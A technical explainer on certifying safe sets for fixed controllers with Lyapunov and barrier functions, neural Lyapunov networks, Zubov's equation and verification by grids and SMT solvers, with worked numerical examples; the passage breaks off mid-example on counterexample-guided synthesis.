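# Neural-network safe sets with Lyapunov constraints, and how far they extend to image-based controllers

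## What makes a set of states safe for a fixed controller?

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a machine into commands for its motors or valves. Few controllers work from every starting condition. One that balances a pole upright can recover when the pole leans a little, but past some angle the motor lacks the torque to bring it back, and the pole falls. So control theorists try to determine which starting conditions a finished controller can handle. Where people could get hurt, they want a proof, because a thousand successful trials don't guarantee that the next one will succeed.

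Such proofs usually use a Lyapunov function, a kind of artificial energy that falls at every step as the machine settles. The theory is more than a century old, but general numerical methods for finding these functions appeared only in the decade or so before 2022, according to the survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022). Neural networks are among the newest of these methods, and the older theory determines what they have to achieve.

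### States, policies and regions of attraction

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that determine how it evolves: for a pendulum, its angle and its angular velocity. Time runs in steps. At each step the controller applies an action u, say a torque, and the dynamics f carry the state to the next one, x′ = f(x, u). A fixed policy π is a controller that maps states to actions and does not change while somebody analyses it. Putting u = π(x) into the dynamics removes the last free choice, and a map from the present state to the next remains, the closed-loop dynamics:

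x′ = f(x, π(x)) = f_π(x)

Whether the policy is a small matrix or a large neural network, the theory uses only the map f_π. Applying this map repeatedly from a starting state produces a trajectory.

An equilibrium is a state that f_π maps to itself, such as the pole standing upright and still. The formulas below assume coordinates shifted so that the equilibrium is at the origin. The region of attraction (ROA) is the set of all states from which trajectories converge to the equilibrium. A set is invariant if no trajectory that starts in it leaves it. A safe set is an invariant set inside the ROA that also respects any limits on the machine's state, such as an end stop or a top speed. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) uses "safe" in much this sense for a robot that learns by trial and error. Inside such a set, the robot can collect data and always get back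 to a known point.

The definition requires invariance because a trajectory that eventually converges could first swing far outside the set, perhaps into a wall. It also requires convergence, since a trajectory could otherwise stay inside the set but circle forever.

Simulation alone cannot prove that a set is safe. Each run tests one starting state for a finite time, but the definition of safety covers infinitely many states and has no time limit. Lyapunov's method removes the need to check unlimited time by replacing a statement about whole trajectories with a condition on single steps. That condition must still hold at every state in a continuous set, and proving this requires separate verification methods.

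### Lyapunov's theorem

*Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024), a set of MIT course notes, introduces Lyapunov functions with a pendulum slowed by friction. The pendulum's motion has no convenient closed formula, but its total energy changes at the rate −bω², where b is the friction coefficient and ω the angular velocity. The energy therefore never rises, and the pendulum must end up at rest. A Lyapunov function extends this argument to systems that have no physical energy suited to it.

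In discrete time the theorem runs as follows. Let f_π be locally Lipschitz, which means that near any state a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple. Let the origin be an equilibrium, and let v be a continuous function from states to numbers. Suppose that on some region D around the origin

v(0) = 0, and v(x) > 0 for every other x in D;

v(f_π(x)) − v(x) < 0 for every x in D except 0.

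Then the origin is asymptotically stable, which means that trajectories that start close enough to it stay close and converge to it. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) proves this. A function that satisfies the first line is a Lyapunov candidate. The second line is the decrease condition, and a candidate proved to satisfy it throughout a stated region is a Lyapunov function there.

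An engineer can use level sets to determine how close is "close enough". For a positive number c, the level set V(c) consists of all states x at which v(x) ≤ c. Any bounded level set that lies entirely inside D is a safe set.

V(c) is invariant because every x in V(c) satisfies v(f_π(x)) ≤ v(x) ≤ c. The next state therefore also lies in V(c), and by the same reasoning, every later state does too.

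Trajectories that start in V(c) also converge to the origin. Along a trajectory, v keeps falling and cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit. Suppose that limit were a positive number a. The trajectory would then stay among the states of V(c) with v(x) ≥ a. On that closed and bounded set, the drop v(x) − v(f_π(x)) is continuous and positive, so it has a positive minimum. Since v would fall by at least that minimum at every step, it would drop below a after finitely many steps, a contradiction. The limit is therefore zero, and v is zero only at the origin. The argument needs a bounded level set because on an unbounded one, v could keep falling while the state moved ever farther from the origin.

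If v never rises but can stay constant, V(c) is still invariant, though convergence no longer follows automatically. The pendulum's energy behaves this way because the pendulum stops for an instant at the turning point of each swing and loses no energy at that instant. Tedrake proves convergence with LaSalle's theorem, using the fact that the pendulum cannot stay still unless it is already at an equilibrium.

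Discrete time adds a problem when the decrease condition is checked only inside a box and the part of V(c) in that box is taken as the safe set. Because each step is a jump, the next state from a point near the edge may land outside the box, where v is still below c but the condition has not been checked. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a verification program, therefore also require that the next state from every state in the proposed safe set lie in the box. Bof and colleagues do not address this possibility in their proof. The omission does not affect a theorem about states near the origin, where continuity keeps the jumps short, but a claim about a particular region must account for them.

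### A worked example

Take a plant (the engineers' word for the thing under control) with a single state variable and the dynamics x′ = 1.5x + 0.5x³ + u. With no control, u = 0, each step multiplies a small x by about 1.5, and the state runs away from the origin. The policy u = −x changes the closed loop to

x′ = 0.5x + 0.5x³.

Near the origin the state now roughly halves at each step, while far out the cubic term takes over. Let the candidate be v(x) = x². Over one step it changes by

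v(x′) − v(x) = x²(0.5 + 0.5x²)² − x² = −¼x²(3 + x²)(1 − x²).

The factor ¼x²(3 + x²) is positive for every x except 0, so the sign depends only on 1 − x². The function decreases exactly when 0 < |x| < 1.

The level set V(c) is the interval from −√c to √c. Whenever c is below 1, it fits inside the decrease region and is therefore safe. With c = 0.81, the proof covers the interval from −0.9 to 0.9. A trajectory starting at 0.9 passes through 0.81, 0.68, 0.49, 0.31 and 0.17 on its way to zero. A trajectory starting at 1.1 grows to 1.22, 1.51, 2.46, 8.67 and then very large numbers.

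The proof fails at c = 1 because the points 1 and −1 are also equilibria. The closed interval from −1 to 1 is invariant, but a system that starts at either end stays there, so the region of attraction is the open interval between them. No level set with c < 1 covers all of it, though c = 0.99 covers 99.5% of its length. Tedrake's notes contain a continuous-time version of this system, in which x changes at the rate −x + x³, and a multiple of x² recovers the whole region of attraction there too.

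### Barrier functions: avoidance without convergence

Sometimes nobody minds whether the system settles, as long as it never enters a forbidden region. A barrier function proves that and nothing more. For a fixed policy in discrete time, the conditions in *Control Closure Certificates* (2025) reduce to three:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every permitted starting state.
- B(x) > 0 at every forbidden state.
- Whenever B(x) ≤ 0, also B(f_π(x)) ≤ 0.

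By induction, B never becomes positive on a trajectory from a permitted initial state, so the trajectory never reaches a forbidden state. The system x′ = −x, where x′ is the next state, alternates between x and −x forever, but B(x) = x² − 1 proves that a trajectory that starts between −1 and 1 stays there.

*Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) notes that such a function exists whenever the system avoids the forbidden region. For example, B could be −1 at every state reachable from a permitted start and +1 everywhere else. The hard part is finding a B that someone can write down and check.

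If v is a Lyapunov function, then v(x) − c is a barrier function for each safe level c, but not every barrier function yields a Lyapunov function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, consider a Lyapunov function needlessly strict when the only aim is avoidance, because it forces every smaller level set to be invariant as well. They also call a system safe if it stays within a given set. Under the definitions used here, that is invariance, and a safe set must also have convergence.

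### Why the shape of v matters

In the worked example x² fitted the region of attraction perfectly, but only because both happen to be symmetric about the origin. Consider instead the closed loop

x′ = 0.5x − 0.25x² + 0.25x³.

The system's equilibria are −1, 0 and 2, and every start strictly between −1 and 2 converges to 0. The function x² decreases everywhere in that interval except at 0, so the decrease condition holds throughout the region of attraction. But the level sets of x² are symmetric, so the largest that fit stop just short of −1 and 1. This leaves the states from 1 to 2, a third of the region, without a proof, even though the controller brings them to 0. An asymmetric function v, equal to x² for negative x and x²/4 for positive x, has level sets that run from −√c to 2√c, which cover nearly the whole region when c is just below 1.

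The same thing happens in higher dimensions, where it is harder to repair by hand. The standard candidate there is quadratic, v(x) = xᵀPx, with a matrix P that makes v positive everywhere except at the origin (a positive definite matrix). Engineers get P from a linear approximation. Close to the origin f_π(x) is nearly Ax for some matrix A, and if all eigenvalues of A are below 1 in absolute value, the equation

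AᵀPA − P = −Q

has exactly one positive definite solution P for any positive definite Q. Bof and colleagues prove this, and also that the resulting v is a Lyapunov function for the nonlinear system in some neighbourhood of the origin. In the worked example A = 0.5, and choosing Q = 1 gives P = 4/3, which has the same family of level sets as x².

A quadratic candidate is easy to obtain, but its level sets are always ellipsoids, and a region of attraction need not be one. Richards and colleagues call this a shape mismatch. States outside the certified ellipsoid may still be safe, but a robot that may only explore states proven safe cannot visit them.

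### Sums of squares, the older remedy

Before neural networks, the main way to get more flexible level sets was to allow polynomials of higher degree. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares of other polynomials cannot be negative anywhere. Finding such a decomposition is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that can be solved efficiently. The candidate has the form v(x) = m(x)ᵀQm(x), where m(x) is a list of monomials, such as x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂, that the engineer picks beforehand, and Q is a positive semidefinite matrix that the solver finds.

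The decrease condition has to hold only inside V(c), and a multiplier takes care of that restriction. One looks for a polynomial s(x), itself a sum of squares, for which

v(x) − v(f_π(x)) − s(x)(c − v(x))

is a sum of squares. Inside the level set c − v(x) is at least zero, so the drop in v is at least zero too; a small extra margin makes it strict. In the worked example with c = 1, the choice s(x) = ¼x²(3 + x²) makes the whole expression vanish, and zero is a sum of squares. The factorisation above was thus already a sum-of-squares proof, done by hand.

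Tedrake has found sum-of-squares searches surprisingly effective in practice and thinks the regional version could be a standard tool for serious robotics. *Sequential sum-of-squares programming for analysis of nonlinear systems* (2022) applies the approach to two-state and four-state models of an aeroplane's motion. However, *Region of Attraction Estimation Using Union Theorem in Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Biswas, Ignatyev and colleagues, 2023) describes the estimates from existing techniques as very conservative and proposes a way to enlarge them. A failed search does not settle whether the system is stable, because some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree, and some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares.

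The bigger restriction is that the dynamics f_π generally need to be polynomial. If they aren't, then in general v(f_π(x)) isn't either, and the solver has no polynomial to decompose. Dawson and colleagues add that the method scales poorly to systems with many state variables.

Richards and colleagues ran into the polynomial requirement on a simulated inverted pendulum with a linear policy and a motor whose torque stops rising at a fixed limit. They could replace the sine in the equations of motion with a Taylor polynomial, but the torque limit puts corners into the dynamics that the method cannot represent. They therefore computed a sixth-degree sum-of-squares candidate for a pendulum without the limit. On the full closed loop, which includes the limit, that candidate gave only a small safe level set. A neural network trained using only the inputs and outputs of f_π gave a safe level set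 that covered most of the region of attraction, more than either the sum-of-squares or the quadratic candidate.

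## How does a neural classifier represent the safe set?

A level set separates states with v(x) ≤ c from the rest. Classifiers in machine learning also compare a score with a threshold, as a spam filter does for each message. Richards and colleagues built their method on this similarity. Their network computes v(x), and the states that score at most c form the proposed safe set. Training moves the edge of that set towards the edge of the region of attraction.

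The classifier's score must also be a Lyapunov function, because a good fit doesn't prove that the set is safe. An ordinary classifier can label nearly every state correctly and still be wrong about a state that matters for safety. The network's structure makes the score positive. Training is meant to make it decrease along the system's trajectories, and a separate check has to confirm that it does.

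### Positivity by construction

The starting point is the sum-of-squares candidate m(x)ᵀQm(x). It equals the squared length of the vector Q^½m(x), whose ingredients are the hand-picked monomials. Richards and colleagues replace this vector with the output φ(x) of a neural network, so that training picks the ingredients:

v(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x)

A squared length is never negative, so v is a Lyapunov candidate if φ maps the origin, and no other state, to zero.

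The network passes the state through a series of layers. Layer ℓ multiplies the previous layer's output by a weight matrix W_ℓ and applies a fixed activation function σ to each component:

y_ℓ = σ(W_ℓ y_{ℓ−1}), with y₀ = x

Most networks also add a constant, called a bias, in each layer. This one has none, because a bias would generally move the image of the origin away from zero. Without biases, φ(x) is zero only when x is zero, provided that no layer's matrix or activation function sends a nonzero vector to zero. This follows by induction over the layers, because if a layer's input is zero only when x is zero, then so is its output.

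Two common activation functions qualify: tanh, and the leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a small positive factor. The ordinary ReLU does not, because it replaces every negative number with zero. For the matrix, Richards and colleagues stack two blocks, the first on top of the second:

W_ℓ = [G₁ᵀG₁ + εI ; G₂]

Training can give G₁ and G₂ any values, I is the identity matrix and ε is a fixed positive number. For any vector y,

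yᵀ(G₁ᵀG₁ + εI)y = ‖G₁y‖² + ε‖y‖²,

which is positive unless y = 0. The top block alone therefore keeps nonzero vectors nonzero.

The drawback is that each layer must have at least as many outputs as inputs, because a matrix with fewer outputs than inputs always sends some nonzero vector to zero. Layers of equal width are also restricted, since they consist only of the symmetric top block, without G₂. A layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs therefore has 2,080 independent weights, compared with 4,096 in an unrestricted layer.

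In return, no training step can break positivity. Nothing in the structure makes v decrease, though.

### The loss function

Ideally, training would pick the weights and the level c so that V(c) covers as much of the region of attraction as possible, with v decreasing at every state in V(c) except the origin. Richards and colleagues recast this as classification. They fix c, since rescaling v has the same effect as changing the level, and give each state x a label y: +1 if x belongs to the region of attraction and −1 if it does not. The network's own verdict is

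ŷ(x) = sign(c − v(x)),

so a state inside the level set counts as safe. The perceptron loss compares the two:

max(0, −y(c − v(x)))

The loss is zero for a correct classification and |c − v(x)| for a wrong one, so it penalises mistakes far from the boundary most. Richards and colleagues chose not to use the hinge loss, a common alternative that also penalises correct classifications too close to the boundary. States can lie arbitrarily close to the edge of the region of attraction, so penalising correct classifications there could shift the boundary from its correct position.

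A second term deals with decrease. For each state in a training batch the full loss is

max(0, −y(c − v(x))) + λ · (y + 1)/2 · max(0, v(f_π(x)) − v(x)).

The factor (y + 1)/2 equals 1 for safe states and 0 for unsafe ones, so the penalty applies only where the theorem requires the Lyapunov function to decrease. The weight λ sets how heavily a violation counts relative to a misclassification. Even a very large λ only discourages violations, and only at the sampled states, so the method includes a proof step after every update.

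### The training loop

The labels presuppose the region of attraction, which is the thing nobody knows. Richards and colleagues get round this by starting from a small set that they can prove safe and working outwards:

1. Find the largest level c_k for which V(c_k) lies inside the decrease region. (They do this with a check on a grid of states.)
2. Draw random states from a somewhat larger level set, V(a·c_k), with a factor a above 1.
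3. Simulate each of these states for T steps.
4. Label a state safe if it ends up in V(c_k), and unsafe otherwise.
5. Update the weights by gradient descent on the loss, then return to step 1.

Because V(c_k) is itself a safe set, the only possible labeling error is marking a safe state "unsafe", which can happen when its trajectory takes more than T steps to reach V(c_k).

One update is easy to follow by hand on the closed loop x′ = 0.5x + 0.5x³. Let the network have a single weight θ, with v(x) = θx², and set c = 1 and θ = 4. The level set is |x| ≤ 0.50. It lies inside the decrease region |x| < 1, so it is safe. Now take the state 0.6, just outside. One step carries it to 0.3 + 0.108 = 0.408, which is inside the set, and its label is therefore safe. But v(0.6) = 1.44 is above 1, so the network's verdict is unsafe and the loss is 0.44. The decrease penalty is zero because v falls, from 1.44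 to 0.67. The derivative of the loss with respect to θ is x² = 0.36, and a gradient step of size 0.5 gives

θ = 4 − 0.5 · 0.36 = 3.82.

The level set widens from |x| ≤ 0.50 to |x| ≤ 0.51. Seven such steps on the same state bring θ to 2.74, at which point the set extends just past |x| = 0.6 and the loss is zero.

With the original θ = 4 and T = 1, the state 0.7 would be wrongly labeled unsafe. It converges, but one simulated step takes it only to 0.52, just outside the set. A second step would take it to 0.33 and correct the label.

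Updates can also shrink the set. If θ had dropped to 0.8, the level set would extend to |x| = 1.12, past the edge of the region of attraction at 1. The state 1.1 moves away to 1.22, so its label is unsafe, but it is inside the level set because v(1.1) = 0.97. An update with the same step size would raise θ to 1.41 and shrink the set to |x| ≤ 0.84, well short of the true edge.

The example fixes the certified level at 1 to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. A search for the largest safe level would have found every level below 4 acceptable before any training, because x² already has the right shape for this system. With two or more state variables, the initial shape is usually wrong, so training has to change it.

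### The pendulum experiment

Richards and colleagues tested the loop on the torque-limited pendulum from their sum-of-squares comparison, using time steps of 0.01 seconds. They derived the linear policy with a standard method, the linear quadratic regulator, for a linearised pendulum with no torque limit. With the limit, the pendulum fell over beyond a certain angle.

The network had three layers of 64 tanh units, with target level c = 1 and penalty weight λ = 1000. The loss divided the decrease penalty by v(x) to give states near the origin more weight, and training took ten gradient steps between proofs. The measure of success was the share of convergent states that the certified set contained, based on simulations from every state on a fine grid. Over 18 rounds, both this share and the certified level rose towards 1, with some setbacks.

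The network's safe set was larger than those of the quadratic and sum-of-squares candidates, but the comparison was uneven because only the network was trained on the closed loop with the torque limit. The result supports using a method that needs no particular form of dynamics. It is weaker evidence that neural networks draw better boundaries than polynomials where both apply. The comparison also covers only one system with two state variables, and Richards and colleagues published it as a plot, without numerical values for the areas.

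### Where training can fail

Richards and colleagues acknowledge that the loop does not guarantee that the certified set will converge to the region of attraction or grow from one round to the next. The certified level may never reach the target c, since gradient descent can get stuck in a local optimum.

In the experiment, the safe set tended to shrink when v failed to decrease near the origin. Both v and its change per step are zero at the origin, so the change is close to zero nearby, and a small shift in the weights can flip its sign. The heavy penalty and the division by v(x) were meant to prevent this.

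They also claim that the candidate can always identify at least part of the region of attraction, without ever calling an unsafe state safe. The second half holds whenever the proof step is sound. The first half is too strong. Take two state variables with the linear closed loop

x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂, x₂′ = 0.5x₂.

Every trajectory converges to the origin, but v can still increase along the way. The network's structure permits a v close to x₁² + x₂² near the origin. With such a v, the step from (0, δ) to (2δ, 0.5δ) increases v more than fourfold, however small δ is. Every level set contains such states, so none passes the check. The structure therefore guarantees only a candidate Lyapunov function, which needs training to be useful.

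Tanh outputs also cause a problem far from the origin. Each output lies between −1 and 1, so with 64 outputs, v stays below 64 everywhere, and the level set at c = 64 is the entire state space. Level sets can also be unbounded at smaller values of c. For example, tanh²(x₁) + tanh²(x₂) stays below 2, but its level set at c = 1 contains the whole of both axes. The convergence argument does not cover unbounded sets, so a user of tanh outputs must ensure that the certified set is bounded and stays inside the region where the decrease condition holds. Leaky ReLU layers avoid this problem because each layer shrinks a vector by at most a fixed factor, so v grows at least in proportion to ‖x‖² and every level set is bounded.

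### Zubov's equation

The classifier's labels determine where the boundary should lie. Inside the boundary, v can take any form as long as it decreases. An older approach, going back to the mathematician V. I. Zubov, specifies the whole function.

Give every state a running cost q(x), zero at the origin and positive elsewhere, such as ‖x‖². Add it up along the trajectory x₀ = x, x₁, x₂, … that starts at x:

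U(x) = q(x₀) + q(x₁) + q(x₂) + …

If the trajectory converges to the origin fast enough, the sum is finite. Serry, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, assume exponential convergence near the origin, which is sufficient. From a start outside the region of attraction, the state always keeps some minimum distance from the origin. Each step then adds at least a fixed amount, and the sum is infinite. The region of attraction is thus exactly the set where U is finite. Moving one step along the trajectory removes the first term, so

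U(x) − U(f_π(x)) = q(x).

This is the decrease condition with the size of the decrease specified. U is a maximal Lyapunov function, meaning that its level sets together fill the whole region of attraction.

A network would struggle to fit U, because it goes to infinity at the boundary, just where accuracy matters most. *Learning Robust Regions of Attraction Using Rollout-Enhanced Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025), which extends the approach to systems under disturbance, gives this as the reason for Zubov's bounded version. One common form is

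W(x) = 1 − e^{−U(x)}, with W(x) = 1 wherever U is infinite.

The region of attraction is now the set where W(x) < 1. Substituting W into the equation for U gives a discrete-time form of Zubov's equation:

1 − W(x) = e^{−q(x)} (1 − W(f_π(x)))

For the map x′ = 0.5x + 0.5x³, the cost q(x) = ln(1 + ¾x² + ¼x⁴) gives an exact solution. Inside the region of attraction, U(x) = −ln(1 − x²), and therefore W(x) = x². At the states 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, U is 1.66, 3.92 and 6.22, while W is 0.81, 0.98 and 0.998. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, find the same W for the continuous-time system in which x changes at the rate −x + x³. The map approximates that system in time steps of 0.5.

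Serry and colleagues prove that the equation has only one bounded solution that is continuous at the origin and zero there. In the case without state limits, if W₁ and W₂ are two such solutions, their difference D satisfies D(x) = e^{−q(x)}D(f_π(x)), so following a trajectory for k steps multiplies D by e to the power of the accumulated cost. If the trajectory converges to the origin, D must approach zero by continuity, but the multiplication never reduces its magnitude, so D must be zero from the start. If the trajectory does not converge, the accumulated cost goes to infinity, and D would be unbounded unless it were zero from the start. The condition at the origin is essential because the constant function W = 1 also satisfies the equation.

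To account for state limits, Serry and colleagues multiply the running cost by a factor that rises to infinity at the edge of the permitted region and is infinite beyond it. A single forbidden state on a trajectory then makes U infinite and W equal to 1, so the set where W < 1 contains only states whose trajectories converge without breaking a limit.

### Training a network on Zubov's equation

A neural network trained to satisfy an equation of this kind is called "physics-informed". Serry and colleagues sample states from a box and penalise both the squared gap between the two sides of the equation and the squared distance between the network's output and values of W estimated by simulation. A state whose trajectory leaves the permitted region or diverges gets the target value 1. For the other states, they add up the cost over a long but finite run and rescale it so that the targets spread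 over the range from 0 to 1.

The classifier learns a yes-or-no answer for each state, whereas this loss supplies a number for states on both sides of the boundary. Liu and colleagues regard covering both sides as decisive. Training on the decrease inequality has to take place within the region of attraction, so part of that region must be chosen in advance, while Zubov's equation can be trained on a box that contains the whole region. They describe their work as the first to produce verified sets close to the full region using neural Lyapunov functions. Five years earlier, Richards and colleagues had come close for a pendulum by expanding the training region over successive rounds.

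A trained solution is only an approximation and proves nothing until a verifier has checked it. Liu and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 30 units, then looked for the highest level they could verify. They compared the results with sixth-degree sum-of-squares functions on two systems. One was the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, which becomes harder as its stiffness parameter μ grows. The other was a model of two electrical machines on a power grid, whose equations contain a sine. The last two columns of the table give the verified share of the region of attraction.

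| System | Highest verified level of W | Neural network | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, μ = 1 | 0.898 | 95.64% | 94.17% |
| Van der Pol, μ = 3 | 0.640 | 85.12% | 70.88% |
| Two machines | 0.742 | 82.52% | 18.53% |

The two methods perform almost equally on the easy polynomial system. The network's advantage grows as the dynamics get stiffer, and is by far the largest on the power system, where the sum-of-squares method had to use a Taylor expansion of the sine. The Van der Pol system is the fairer test because the sum-of-squares method could use the true equations. The network's advantage there is 14 percentage points at μ = 3, though this is a single two-state system.

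In theory the verified level could come arbitrarily close to 1, but none of the three exceeds 0.9. Liu and colleagues attribute this to approximation error and a compromise on network size, since a larger network could fit W better but would have been too large for their verifier. Serry and colleagues verified discrete-time versions of both systems with circular obstacles in the state space, and their neural sets were larger than the quadratic ones. Both projects used *LyZNet* (2024), a Python tool for learning and verifying neural Lyapunov functions. *Learning Neural Maximal Lyapunov Functions on SO(n)* (2026) extends the approach to systems whose state includes a rotation.

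### Anchored networks

Classical theorems on neural networks do not establish whether a large enough network could, in principle, certify nearly all of the region of attraction. They guarantee that some network matches any smooth function and its slope to within any chosen error, but no fixed error is small enough to ensure a valid Lyapunov function near the origin. For example, on the interval from −1 to 1, the function x² + 0.01x differs from x² by at most 0.01 in both value and slope, but it is negative between −0.01 and 0, so it is not even a Lyapunov candidate.

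Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, solves this by multiplication. Let v₀ be a function already proved to be a Lyapunov function near the origin, for instance a quadratic one, and let N be an ordinary tanh network. The anchored network is

H(x) = v₀(x) · e^{N(x) − N(0)}.

Because N is bounded, the exponential lies between two positive constants. H is therefore zero only at the origin, and it grows without limit wherever v₀ does. Every level set of H is bounded, even though the network inside uses tanh. Liu then uses tanh H(x), which has the same family of level sets as H, as a bounded function in the style of Zubov's W.

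At the origin the exponential equals 1, so H inherits its behaviour there from v₀. Liu proves that H decreases in some neighbourhood of the origin for every setting of the network's weights. His proof is for continuous time, but for a quadratic anchor the reason is just as visible in steps:

H(x′)/H(x) = v₀(x′)/v₀(x) · e^{N(x′) − N(x)}

Near a stable equilibrium with a suitable quadratic v₀, the first factor stays below a constant smaller than 1. The second approaches 1 as x and x′ approach the origin, so the product is also below 1 close enough to the origin. This also works for the linear system on which x₁² + x₂² failed, provided that v₀ comes from the matrix equation for P. The neighbourhood where the product is below 1 depends on the weights and can be very small.

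The main theorem concerns the rest of the region. Liu first constructs a maximal Lyapunov function U that equals v₀ near the origin, so the network has to learn only the correction ln(U/v₀), which is zero there. U is an integral along the trajectory from each state, and the integrand x² can be too small far from the origin. If x changes at the rate −x − x⁵, for example, every trajectory converges, but distant states move inwards so fast that the integral of x² is less than π/4 from any start. The resulting U is bounded, so it is not maximal in Liu's sense, which requires every level set to be bounded. He therefore uses an integrand that is larger far from the origin.

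By the theorem, for any two different levels of U, there is an anchored tanh network that decreases throughout the larger level set, except at the origin. The network also has an invariant set that contains the smaller level set and lies inside the larger one. Raising both levels step by step produces invariant sets that together fill the region of attraction.

So this family of networks does not have the shape mismatch that limits quadratic candidates. The theorem covers continuous-time systems whose leading terms near the origin are homogeneous (all of the same degree) and stable on their own. It does not bound the size of the network or guarantee that gradient descent will find the right weights or that a verifier can check them.

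Liu verified two examples with two state variables each. The first was the two-machine system. The second has cubic leading terms, so its linear approximation vanishes and cannot supply a quadratic anchor. No polynomial Lyapunov function exists for those terms either, so he trained a small network to serve as v₀, verified it, and built the larger function on top of it. For a third example, with ten state variables, Liu drew about a million random states, and the decrease condition held at all of the roughly 524,000 inside the proposed set. He calls this numerical evidence and not a certificate, because proofs in that many dimensions remain hard for current verifiers.

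## How is the decrease condition proved for every state?

Training and random testing, such as Liu's test of his ten-state example, check the decrease condition only at sampled states. A proof has to cover every state with a finite amount of computation.

### Checking a grid of states

Richards and colleagues cover the region with a grid. Let Δv(x) = v(f_π(x)) − v(x) be the change in v over one step, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of Δv, so that moving the state by a distance d changes Δv by at most Ld. Place the grid points so that no state in the region is farther than τ from the nearest one. For a state x with nearest grid point p, this gives

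Δv(x) ≤ Δv(p) + Lτ.

If Δv(p) < −Lτ at every grid point, then Δv is negative throughout the region.

Take the closed loop x′ = 0.5x + 0.5x³ with v(x) = x² on the interval |x| ≤ 0.9. Here

Δv(x) = −¾x² + ½x⁴ + ¼x⁶,

and the slope of this function stays below 0.994 in absolute value, so L = 1 is a valid choice. With τ = 0.01, each grid point covers an interval of length 0.02, and 90 points (±0.01, ±0.03 and so on up to ±0.89) cover the whole range. Each of them has to satisfy Δv < −0.01. The outermost points pass easily, with Δv = −0.156. In all, 78 points pass, which proves that v decreases wherever 0.12 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.9. The twelve points nearest the origin fail.

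The constant L must be a true upper bound. An estimate from sampled slopes can be too small, and then the check proves nothing. If L_v and L_f are Lipschitz constants of v and f_π, then L_v(L_f + 1) is a valid but loose Lipschitz constant for Δv. In the example, it is 1.8 × 2.715, or about 4.9, which is five times the true value. With this L, the check on the same grid fails for |x| below about 0.26. For a neural network, multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a vector gives an upper bound, but this bound is usually far above the true constant, so the grid has to be finer.

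### The gap at the origin

The twelve failures in the example are false alarms, since v does decrease at those points. The check fails there because Δv approaches zero at the origin, while the required margin Lτ is the same everywhere. Using ten times as many grid points only shrinks the gap from 0.12 to about 0.037, and no finite grid removes it.

This also affects the search for the largest safe level. Richards and colleagues go through the grid points in order of increasing v. Taken literally, this search would stop at once because the points with the lowest v fail. A working version therefore has to treat the neighbourhood of the origin separately.

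Linearisation can do that. Write f_π(x) = Ax + r(x), where the remainder r satisfies ‖r(x)‖ ≤ M‖x‖² near the origin. Let v(x) = xᵀPx with AᵀPA − P = −Q, as before, and let q be the smallest eigenvalue of Q. Expanding Δv gives

Δv(x) ≤ −‖x‖² (q − 2‖AᵀP‖M‖x‖ − ‖P‖M²‖x‖²).

The bracket is positive once ‖x‖ is small enough, and the formula gives an explicit radius. The grid's margin was constant, but here the error shrinks faster than the decrease as ‖x‖ gets smaller. In the example, A = 0.5, P = 1 and Q = 0.75. For |x| ≤ 0.12, the remainder 0.5x³ satisfies the bound with M = 0.06, and the bracket is at least 0.74. So v drops by at least 74% per step in this range, which closes the gap.

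A neural v is not exactly quadratic near the origin, but the proof doesn't require it to be. Suppose a verifier proves that v decreases on a level set V(c), except in a small ball around the origin. Suppose also that the ball lies in a level set of a quadratic Lyapunov function, and that this level set lies inside V(c). Then, as in the proof of Lyapunov's theorem, every trajectory from V(c) reaches the ball after finitely many steps, and the quadratic function proves convergence from there. LyZNet combines a quadratic and a neural function in this way.

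A worse problem with grids is that the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 90 points along every axis, and with distance measured by the largest difference in any coordinate, a system with six state variables needs 90⁶ points, or about 5 × 10¹¹, and one with twelve needs about 3 × 10²³. At a billion points per second, checking the first grid would take about nine minutes and the second about nine million years. Later methods avoid this by concentrating the computation where the inequality is close to failing, or by using the structure of the network.

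### Satisfiability solvers and counterexamples

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that looks for values of variables that satisfy a formula, or proves that there are none. To prove the decrease condition, one asks it for a violation:

Is there an x ≠ 0 with v(x) ≤ c and v(f_π(x)) ≥ v(x)?

The answer "unsat" means that no such state exists, which is the proof. The answer "sat" comes with a state that violates the condition.

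For formulas with sines or exponentials, many projects use the solver dReal. It cuts the region into boxes and discards each box where interval arithmetic rules out a violation. In the worked example, if x lies between 0.82 and 0.90, then v(x) is at least 0.672, while the next state is at most 0.815 and its v at most 0.664, so that interval contains no violation. Five more intervals, with lower ends at 0.69, 0.51, 0.33, 0.19 and 0.10, extend the proof down to 0.10. On each side of the origin, these six intervals prove the condition on a slightly larger range than 39 grid points did. The intervals can be wide where the decrease is large, and the method needs no Lipschitz constant.

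dReal also has trouble near the origin. Its positive answer, "δ-sat", means only that the query has a solution when loosened by a tolerance δ. In the worked example, with δ = 0.001, any state within about 0.037 of the origin satisfies the loosened query, although no violation exists. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats δ-sat as inconclusive. An "unsat" answer is still a valid proof. Users of dReal usually leave out a small neighbourhood of the origin, which then needs a separate argument.

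A counterexample also shows the learner where the candidate is wrong. In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), a learner trains a candidate, a solver searches for a violation, and the learner adds whatever the solver finds to the training data and tries again. The linear system on which the candidate x₁² + x₂² failed shows how this goes:

x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂, x₂′ = 0.5x₂.

Let the candidate be v = x₁² + βx₂², with β = 1 to begin with.

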